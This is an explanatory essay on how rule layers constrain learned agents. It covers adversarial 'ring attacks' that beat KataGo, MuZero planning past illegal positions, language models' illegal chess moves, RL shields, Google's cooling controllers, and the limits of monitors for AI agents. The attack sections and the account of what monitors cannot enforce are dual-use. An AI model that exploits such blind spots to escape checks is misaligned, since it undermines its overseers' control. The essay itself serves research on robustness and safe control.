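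For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional design used in KataGo with a *transformer*. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which the developer's explanation depends on, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained a transformer-based Go program to roughly the level of top human players, but a new ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

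These defences did make attacks take more computing power, and the researchers think full robustness may be possible if a program trains against enough different attacks. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks would help. They showed that great playing strength and a simple repair are not enough to make a program robust.

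### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become stronger since then, but nobody seems to have published a test of its newest networks against freshly trained adversaries. KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. The site rates them using about two million games between KataGo networks. These games measure ordinary strength well, but they can't reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The ring attack went unnoticed through years of such games.

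In summer 2026 KataGo moved to transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, which is encouraging, but the company sells the analysis. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer and convolutional layers and tested the result on 24 games that the original adversary had played. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24%. However, that adversary had no chance to adapt, and later adversaries beat every repair by adapting.

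People can sometimes beat KataGo without such tricks if they get a head start. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a three-game series against it, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents as a first. He had a two-stone handicap, which Cheon (2026) noted in a report on his first win in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He does not appear to have used a ring attack, so the series is weak evidence of whether that weakness remains.

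### How far does more search help?

Someone who trusts AlphaGo's design could reply that its rules also help reveal the network's errors. The search plays out moves and scores finished games by the true rules, so its results can show that the network is wrong, and an unlimited search would not need a network.

This reply is right about shallow mistakes. The pass attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, probably because the loss was only two passes away and the search could reach the final score. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to beat an early ring adversary, it chose a losing move every time with 1,600 visits but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. One of the later ring attacks on the arms-race version of KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

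Deeper traps are harder to detect because the search relies on the network to decide where to look and when to stop. If the policy network gives the fatal reply a low probability, the search rarely tries it. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later attacks by the research institute FAR.AI, suggests that low scores of this kind hide the disaster from the search. If the search stops a few moves short of the capture, the value network rates the position as safe. Q, the move's score, is also an average over simulations, so the first few that reach the capture barely change it. If 990 simulations return +0.98 and ten return −1, the move still scores 0.96. Once the search finds the fatal reply, more visits will shift the average as it learns to prefer that reply.

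The adversary can also adapt to a deeper search. After training against versions of KataGo that searched more, it set traps that took longer to close, with an average of 8.4 moves between the fatal mistake and the capture instead of 6.4. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and let it search each for a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. *Beyond the Board* reports that increasing the December 2023 KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to 65,536 cut the newer adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%, which is still high for a weak player.

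Some evidence from outside Go supports search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, and the paper attributes the better result to search. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

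Exact solvers avoid the problem by searching until they have a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem in which Black must sacrifice some stones to capture others. A network rated one position from it at 0.99 for White, close to a certain win. The researchers consider this rating inaccurate and attribute it to the rarity of such patterns in the network's training. After examining 46,557 positions, their faster solver proved that Black could live.

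That works for a fight in one part of the board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) gives an idea of how much computation whole games need. Its solver uses a learned network to choose what to examine first, but the network affects only the speed, and the proof holds even if those choices are poor. On a five-by-six board, which has 30 points compared with 361 on a full board, one of the proofs splits into a separate case for each possible first move. Each case except passing took between 60 and 238 billion search steps.

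## Does the guarantee survive when the planner learns the rules itself?

More search can correct some of KataGo's mistakes because its simulated moves and final scores follow the real rules of Go. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, searches without a rule program, using a neural network that has learned from experience what follows each action. The guarantee that it plays only legal moves survives because it receives a list of legal moves from the game before each search, but its predictions about later moves can break the rules.

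### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted a planner for settings such as robotics, where nobody can supply exact rules or a perfect simulator. Their planner, MuZero, has three learned functions. The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into an array of numbers called a *hidden state*. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

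To look three moves ahead, MuZero computes

s⁰ = h(observations), s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹), s² = g(s¹, a²), s³ = g(s², a³),

leaving out the rewards, and then applies f to s³. It never constructs a board for any of these future positions. In training, it takes a stretch of a real game, applies g to the next five actions in it, and adjusts the weights so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the recorded ones. Nothing requires a hidden state to describe a board, as long as the predictions come out right.

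MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

AlphaZero's search relies on its rule program for the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three:

- **The next position.** The dynamics function g predicts a new hidden state.
- **The legal moves.** MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root, where it can ask the game which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree there is no mask. The search mostly avoids illegal moves there because the network learns to give a low probability to moves that never occur in its training games.
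- **The end of the game.** The search can continue past the end. Training treats a finished game as a state that goes on forever with the same result, so the predicted value should stay the same however far the search continues.

Inside the tree, then, a soft constraint has replaced a hard one.

### Why the executed moves stay legal

The proof that AlphaGo's moves are legal depends only on the edges at the root, and MuZero still masks illegal moves there. The proof therefore also applies to MuZero, as long as the mask removes the illegal edges and doesn't just set their probabilities to zero. It holds for any weights, including those of the learned dynamics function g.

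MuZero's network starts without the rules, but the game program still has them, and it supplies the legal moves and determines the winner. In security engineering, a checker that every action must pass through is called a *reference monitor*. A later section covers reference monitors for language-model agents.

A rule change shows what enforcing the rules inside the search tree contributes. Suppose someone bans castling in chess after training has finished. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero would castle again, because the list of legal moves each gets at the root would no longer include it. But MuZero's search could still include castling by either side deeper in the tree, where AlphaZero's rule program would remove it. MuZero might therefore spend three moves clearing the space between its king and rook, and then be unable to castle. More training under the new rules should fix this.

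### Impossible positions in the search tree

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what MuZero's hidden states contain. They trained MuZero to play Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (where the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. They also trained a *decoder*, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen.

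For the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate at first but blurry by twenty moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

One decoded Gomoku tree contains a move that places a stone on an occupied point. In another branch, the game continues after Black wins, and White also completes a row of five. The decoded boards blur at these impossible positions. More of the tree lies beyond the end of the game when the search is larger or the real game is nearly over, because fewer valid continuations remain.

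White's late row of five did not change the predicted value, which still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues tested this further by running the model for 100 steps past the end of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps. This is probably because of how finished games were treated in training, so the result gives little reason to expect the model to cope with other impossible positions.

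MuZero plays so well with a model like this partly because its search averages many values. In Go, the average over a line of 15 or 30 predicted positions was more accurate than the values of single positions, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. But if the model consistently overrates some kind of move, averaging will not remove the error.

Guei and colleagues found that more search helped in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a milder effect. Their MuZero kept improving at Go with searches a hundred times longer than those in training, but its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. A longer search with a learned model gets closer to the outcome the model predicts, which may differ from the real outcome that a search with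 the true rules would approach. Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks than the original MuZero, so a full-sized network might still perform well with larger searches.

### Predictions for unfamiliar actions

The learned model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander. At each sampled state, they ranked every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's errors in predicting rewards were larger for less likely sequences.

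He and colleagues then let the search explore freely by removing the policy's probabilities, so that all actions started out equally promising, and replacing the value network with random rollouts inside the learned model. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though far less well than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. With the policy's probabilities restored, planning did only modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well.

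This is a problem for anyone who adds a rule to a trained agent. If the rule blocks something the agent usually does, the agent has to choose among actions it has seldom tried, for which its predictions are worst. The rule still blocks the action, but the agent may choose badly among the others. He et al. did not test added rules, so how much damage this does is an open question.

*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (Oliveira and Oliveira, 2022) describes an approach between AlphaZero's and MuZero's. It trains a network to predict which actions are legal, so that the search can avoid the rest at every node. This suits search methods that don't use a policy's probabilities to choose where to look. But the network can wrongly exclude a legal move or allow an illegal one. Below the root, such a mistake only makes the agent play worse, but at the root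 it could produce an illegal move.

### Language models without a mask

Language models learn the rules of chess from text, and usually nothing blocks the illegal moves they propose. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) measured how often models propose such moves. It tested them on 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The models received each position as text and had to name the best move without tools.

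| Player | Known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Lc0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of illegal moves. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, which partly explains why GPT-5 did better. Claude also hit a length limit on 40% of the randomly placed positions, and excluding those replies, its illegal-move rate there is 54.3%. Newer models probably make fewer illegal moves.

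The rules of chess are the same in all three sets, but the error rates depended heavily on how familiar the positions were. This is partly because the player to move was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, and the models often failed to respond to the check. But the rates also rose in positions without check. Like MuZero's model, these models were least accurate about the rules in positions far from their training data.

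Lc0, the chess engine based on AlphaZero, also played worse in some sets than in others, with an average loss per move ranging from 4 to 54 hundredths of a pawn. But it made no illegal moves, because its rules do not depend on how familiar a position is. A program that picked legal moves at random did better on average than GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, except for GPT-5 in known openings. This is largely because Pleiss and colleagues scored an illegal move as a lost game.

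### Telling a model the rules and checking its moves

We can tell a language model which moves are legal, or have a program check the moves it proposes. Only the check can guarantee that every move played is legal. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 chose legal moves 68% to 75% of the time without "legal move constraints" and 97% to 98% with them. A check that blocked every illegal move would have raised this to 100%.

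*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play whole games against an opponent that moved at random. A model could retrieve the board or the list of legal moves, and the environment checked every move before playing it. A model that failed three times in a row to give a valid action lost the game. Failures to follow instructions, which include malformed commands and illegal moves, ended 71.9% of games for models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% for those with it.

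Kolasani and colleagues also tried removing the option to ask for legal moves. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. With only 30 games per setting, the rise could be chance. The guarantee held in both settings because the environment still checked the moves. Removing the list could change how well a model played, but no illegal move could reach the board.

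Blocking illegal moves can still leave an agent without a legal move to play. In Kaggle's chess contest for language models, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a model gets no list of legal moves and forfeits the game if it fails after three retries. The checking program that Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write also asks for another move after each rejection. In 16 two-player games against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no checker, Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro 38.2%. Some of Flash's advantage may come from illegal moves by Pro, but the result suggests that an outer check can make an agent more capable as well as more restricted.

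### Rules about what happens later

Checking a chess move requires only the current position and the proposed move. Many rules people would want an agent to follow, such as never running out of fuel or never overdrawing an account, are about later states. To enforce one of these, a program has to predict what an action will lead to.

Let B be the set of states to avoid, and let T(s,a) be the actual state that follows action a in state s. A filter with access to T can block every action for which T(s,a) is in B. A filter with only a learned prediction T̂(s,a) will allow an action that leads into B if the model predicts a state outside B. Looking further ahead means applying the model to its own predictions. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a twenty-step prediction would be error-free only 82% of the time.

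The planner also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the highest-scoring plans pass through B. The filter rejects those it recognizes. The planner then picks the highest-scoring plan left, which may well be one whose violation the model missed.

A navigation device with an out-of-date map can cause this kind of trouble even if something checks every turn against the road signs. If the map shows a one-way street as a through road when it is now a dead end, the device can direct the car into it. Every turn will have been legal, but the car can then get out only by driving the wrong way. It can at least stop and wait, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

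It is hard even to write such a rule for the states in MuZero's tree. A programmer can easily test whether a move puts a stone on an occupied point of a board, but the tree contains hidden states instead of boards. The decoder that Guei and colleagues trained could translate these into pictures of the board, but it is also learned, and its pictures were blurry at the positions the rule would need to catch.

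One advantage of language models is that people can read their descriptions of a state, but the models do not always recognize a forbidden state. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 illegal chess positions and told them to reject any that broke the rules. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions, and the paper suggests cross-checking positions with rule-based tools. To check a rule about future states, such a tool would also need its own model of what each action leads to, and that model would have to be correct about actions the agent has never tried.

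## How is a rule layer built where there is no rulebook?

AlphaGo's designers only had to program the existing rules of Go. For a robot or an industrial plant, engineers can compute a rule layer from a statement of what must never happen and a model of what each action can lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning and called the resulting rule layer a *shield*. Like AlphaGo's list of legal moves, a shield limits an agent whatever its network has learned, but it can fail if the model is wrong about what an action can lead to.

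### A car and a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. To make the problem exact, let d be the distance between the car and the cliff, and v the car's speed. At each step the driver changes v by −1, 0 or +1, without going below zero, and the car then moves v closer to the edge. The only rule is that d must stay at 1 or more.

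Suppose the gap is 6 and the speed is 3, or (6, 3) for short. The driver has three options:

| Action | Next state | Does it break the rule now? | Can the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (4, 2) | No | Yes |
| Hold speed | (3, 3) | No | No |
| Accelerate | (2, 4) | No | No |

A legality check that looks one step ahead allows all three. But from (3, 3), even if the driver brakes at every step, the car goes to (1, 2) and then to (0, 1), which is over the edge.

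A car that brakes at every step from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. It can therefore stay safe exactly when

d − v(v − 1)/2 ≥ 1.

The states that satisfy this condition form the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The left-hand side is 3 at (6, 3), 3 at (4, 2) and 0 at (3, 3).

If we call that quantity the margin, braking leaves it unchanged, holding speed reduces it by v, and accelerating reduces it by 2v + 1. The shield therefore always allows braking, allows holding speed if the margin is at least v + 1, and allows accelerating if it is at least 2v + 2. At speed 10, the one-step check still permits an action when the gap is 10, but the car needs a gap of 46 to stop in time.

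AlphaGo can keep its moves legal by checking them one at a time, without such lookahead. A player may always pass, so every position has at least one legal move, and the winning region for legality contains every position.

### Computing the winning region

Most systems have no neat formula like the one for the car, but if the model has a finite number of states, a program can find the winning region by deleting states:

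1. Start with every state that does not itself break the rule.
2. Delete each state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

In the cliff example, the first pass deletes (1, 2), because even braking there takes the car over the edge. The second pass deletes (3, 3), because braking there leads to a deleted state. No pass deletes (4, 3), because the car can stop just in time from there.

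The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region. An agent that starts in the region therefore stays in it. The agent also always has a permitted action, because the program deleted any state without one.

Researchers describe this calculation as a *safety game* between the agent and its environment. The agent picks actions, the environment determines what happens in response, and the agent wins if nothing bad ever happens. They treat the environment as an opponent, even when it isn't hostile, so that the calculation covers the worst case.

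### What the designer has to supply

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level > 0) says that the tank never runs dry. The rule for closing the valve is

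G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. To enforce this, the shield has to record when the valve last switched, much as a Go program needs the game's history to apply the ko rule. The method works only for *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. The next section explains why.

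The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model of only what matters for safety. Here it specifies that between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. It leaves out how the water level affects the heater's energy use, which nobody knows in advance and the agent has to learn. The abstraction must be *conservative*, meaning that it includes everything the real tank could do, though it may include more.

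The resulting game has 602 states. In its solution, the shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that nobody wrote down. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres while none flows out.

If water could actually flow in at three litres per second, the shield might let the tank overflow. The calculation counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so there is no safety guarantee if the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but say it is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state.

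### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, as AlphaZero's mask does with legal moves. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The preemptive shield needs an agent that can work from a list, while the post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

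A shield that corrects actions also has to pick replacements. In the basic construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank actions instead, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets users choose how the replacement is picked. The options include a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, and the safe action that the agent scores highest.

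Corrections also complicate training. When the shield replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one, the training program can either penalize the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward the safe action earned. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and penalizing it does not guarantee that the agent will stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

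Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have *minimum interference*. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation after taking it. The shield therefore never changes the actions of an agent that would have stayed safe in all such environments. This guarantee is relative to the model, so a shield built from a cruder model can still block many actions that are safe in reality.

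### Tests of the first shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method in four simulated settings. The computation times they report for the shields are all two seconds or less.

In one test, a robot on a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A shielded agent reached the maximum score, but an unshielded one that received a large penalty for unsafe actions did not. The shielded agent also learned faster, though partly because it could learn about several of its ranked actions from a single step. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

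The third setting was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Shielding prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. The agent's network received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's simulator, whereas a shield for a real submarine would depend on sensors. In the fourth setting, the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

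The lack of violations was expected, because the proof holds when the model is right, as it was in these simulations. The tests do add evidence that shielding need not make learning slower or worse.

### When the state is partly hidden

The basic method assumes that the current state of the model is known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) removes that assumption. Its shield keeps track of every state the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whichever of those states is the real one. If fog hid the cliff and the gap could be anything from 4 to 20, a car at speed 3 would have to brake as if the gap were 4.

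The designer needs to know which changes of state are possible, but doesn't need to know how likely they are. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model may include changes that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. If the model meets this condition, the agent never enters a bad state, during training or afterwards.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes each. Agents without a shield committed violations in an average of 3,153 episodes, and agents with one committed none. In one task, an agent that could see only nearby squares had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be. The shield barely improved the agent's score in this task, since many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely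 anyway.

### When states and actions are continuous

A program cannot list every state of a robot whose position varies continuously. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) instead expresses the rules as formulas over real numbers. Its simulated robot crosses an unfamiliar space using a laser scanner that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. One rule forbids turning right when a reading is below a set threshold, and another requires each forward step to be shorter than the free distance ahead.

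The designer must know how the robot moves when it carries out a command, but doesn't need a map. Before the robot runs, a program checks that, for every possible input, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If this check succeeds, the shield will always have a permitted action. Ordinary testing can miss situations where no action is permitted. In one configuration, the robot always had a permitted action in 500 test runs, but the check showed that it might not in some other situation.

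Kim and colleagues also tested an agent they had deliberately made dangerous by cutting off its access to the scanner, which the shield could still use. Without the shield, the agent collided in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. With the collision rules, it never collided, and it reached the target in 40% of runs. In many of the others, the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. Success rose to 69% after the researchers added a rule against repeating the same action in the same place and made the shield pick the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal.

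About 1% of runs then ended in a collision, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the scanner's limited number of beams. Their check covers every possible reading, but not obstacles the scanner misses. Still, the shield prevented nearly all of the blind agent's crashes, which supports the main attraction of shields, that they work without any trust in the agent.

### When some risk is unavoidable

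All these shields are designed to rule out violations completely, which can make them useless when rare accidents are possible. Suppose the car's brakes fail once in a hundred attempts, leaving its speed unchanged. At speed 1 with a gap of 50, the car goes over the cliff only if the brakes fail fifty times in a row. But because that could happen, the winning region shrinks to the states where the car is standing still, and the shield never lets it set off.

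One remedy is to allow any action that adds only a little risk, but small risks accumulate over many steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used shields of this type do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by treating risk as a budget. The program first computes, for each state, a close upper estimate of the lowest achievable chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent starts with a budget of, say, 5%. With each action, it declares how much of the budget it would have left in each possible next state.

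The shield accepts the declaration only if the average of these amounts, weighted by each state's probability, is within the current budget. Each state must also receive at least its computed minimum. With a budget of 5% and two equally likely next states, the agent could assign 8% to one and 2% to the other. The researchers prove that the overall chance of reaching an unsafe state then stays at or below p, both in training and in use.

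This requires the designer to know the probability of every change of state that matters for safety, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. They tested limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had over 100,000 states, even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit in every test, but they learned much more slowly than unshielded agents in two tasks where the shortest route ran through lava.

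The limit applies to each run, so a system in constant use needs a much lower one.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that tolerates some risk can't also have minimum interference. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to room A or room B. Each room offers a safe action and one that always causes disaster, and the chance of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both causes disaster every time. The shield therefore has to block the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would have taken it only in that room and stayed within the limit.

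The shield observes only one sequence of events, not the policy behind it, so in room A it can't determine what the agent would have done in room B. A risk budget avoids this problem by requiring the agent to assign the risk to one room or the other before the coin flip.

### When the model comes from data

Exact probabilities are rarely available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples. For each action in each state, the program computes a range that is very likely to contain each true probability. The shield then enforces the risk limit for the worst values in those ranges.

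The method requires samples of every action in every state. It also requires either a list of the possible state changes or a minimum probability for any change that can happen, because samples alone cannot prove that an event is impossible. For example, an event with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. With these samples and this information, the risk limit holds at a confidence level the designer chooses, which was 95% in the tests. In the remaining cases, the ranges miss the true probabilities, and the limit may fail for as long as the shield is in use.

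The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from a single best estimate of each probability often exceeded the risk limit with small or moderate samples. Shields built from ranges stayed within the limit, but their agents earned less reward when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that the researchers could not build a shield.

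Sampling every action in every state includes the disastrous ones. The researchers did this in a simulator, where it does no harm. But anyone with a simulator accurate enough for this already has much of the knowledge the method is supposed to replace. Without one, the method needs data from someone who took the dangerous actions in the real world.

### Google's cooling controllers

Few reinforcement learning projects use shields. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the work of writing models. Their library provides the software, but for most tasks the user still has to write the model. If no action in a state meets the user's risk threshold, their shield permits the least risky ones, so the threshold is not a hard limit there.

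Aircraft engineers use a related arrangement called *run-time assurance*. A monitor switches from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

Google has applied similar checks to a learned controller in its data centres. In 2016, Google and DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings, which human operators then applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded combinations that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' limits, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local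 control system checked that choice against its own limits before applying it.

Operators could take over at any time. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and conventional hand-written rules served as a backup. Over nine months, the improvement in energy efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. Google had set narrow limits at first, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen them.

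*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with the company Trane at two sites, a university cooling plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this controller as reinforcement learning but finds too little evidence to say whether the data-centre system is. How the networks learned their predictions makes little difference to the rule layer.

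Luo and colleagues had to enforce 59 rules about the settings themselves, such as upper and lower limits. At each step, their program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that all satisfied these rules. The networks could choose only from these combinations, so the rules held whatever the networks predicted, as in AlphaGo.

Another 24 rules applied to future sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates, so the program relied on the networks' predictions to check them. It rejected a combination if the predicted value, plus a margin that grew the more several networks disagreed, exceeded the limit. These rules were guaranteed to hold only if the predictions were right. The team had considered a soft constraint, but found it very hard to get specific penalty sizes.

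The predictions were poor at first because the old hand-written controller had varied many settings very little. Networks trained on its data often predicted everything from the state of the plant, without using the settings. A filter that relies on such predictions gives the same result for every combination of settings, safe or unsafe. The team therefore selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained them only on data from the new controller, which made more varied choices, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one.

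One rule prevented chillers, the machines that cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. This resembles the valve rule for the water tank. Before turning a chiller off, the controller has to check that the others will provide enough cooling for the next two hours. A shield would calculate this from a model of the plant, but the team had no accurate simulator, so they wrote rules by hand for how many chillers to run instead of letting the networks decide.

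Nobody had checked in advance that the rules would always leave a permitted action, and at some steps the program rejected every combination. The team then had to find the conflicting rules and revise them with Trane. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the controller handed control back to the building's ordinary controller when it had no safe action. This fallback was always available, like passing in Go. The building's management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before it reached the equipment, much like a post-posed shield.

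Each trial lasted three months, and the new and ordinary controllers ran on alternate days. The new one used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. It stayed within the 24 limits on later readings most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

Writing the rules took a lot of work. The facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all the unacceptable ones in advance. Several times, the team relaxed rules that forbade settings the ordinary controller had used. It also found sensors that reported in different units from those in the rules, which makes the program enforce the wrong limit.

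## Which rules can a filter on actions enforce, and why not intent?

Like a shield, a filter that can only watch an agent and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. This limit holds however well the filter is built. The filter also can't enforce rules about the agent's intentions, because agents with different aims can take exactly the same actions.

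### What a monitor can achieve by stopping an agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems work this way. The monitor observes a single run of the program and has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs.

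The monitor therefore has to judge each run on its own. It can't allow a violation that later steps might make up for, since the run could end before they happen. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that every rule meeting these conditions is a safety property. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is a number i such that all runs beginning with the first i steps of σ break it too, so nothing the program does after step i can repair the violation.

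Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks all sends afterwards. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives similar rules for an AI assistant that handles email and payments. The assistant must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day, and it must not send anything after the user withdraws its access. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that checks such rules against a record of the whole run so far.

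A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who writes to an agent gets an answer. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still reply, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer never gets a reply. In Schneider's example, once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver.

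Adding a deadline turns the rule about customers into a safety property. If the agent must answer within 24 hours, a violation can be identified as soon as that time has passed. But the monitor still can't enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if it stops the agent. So an enforceable rule must be a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states more generally that a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

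Any rule that applies to each run separately can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. In "Answer every customer without revealing another customer's address", the safety part is the ban on revealing addresses and the liveness part is the duty to answer. A monitor that can only stop the agent can enforce the ban but not the duty. An agent that does nothing obeys every rule such a monitor can enforce, so whether an agent does anything useful depends on what it has learned.

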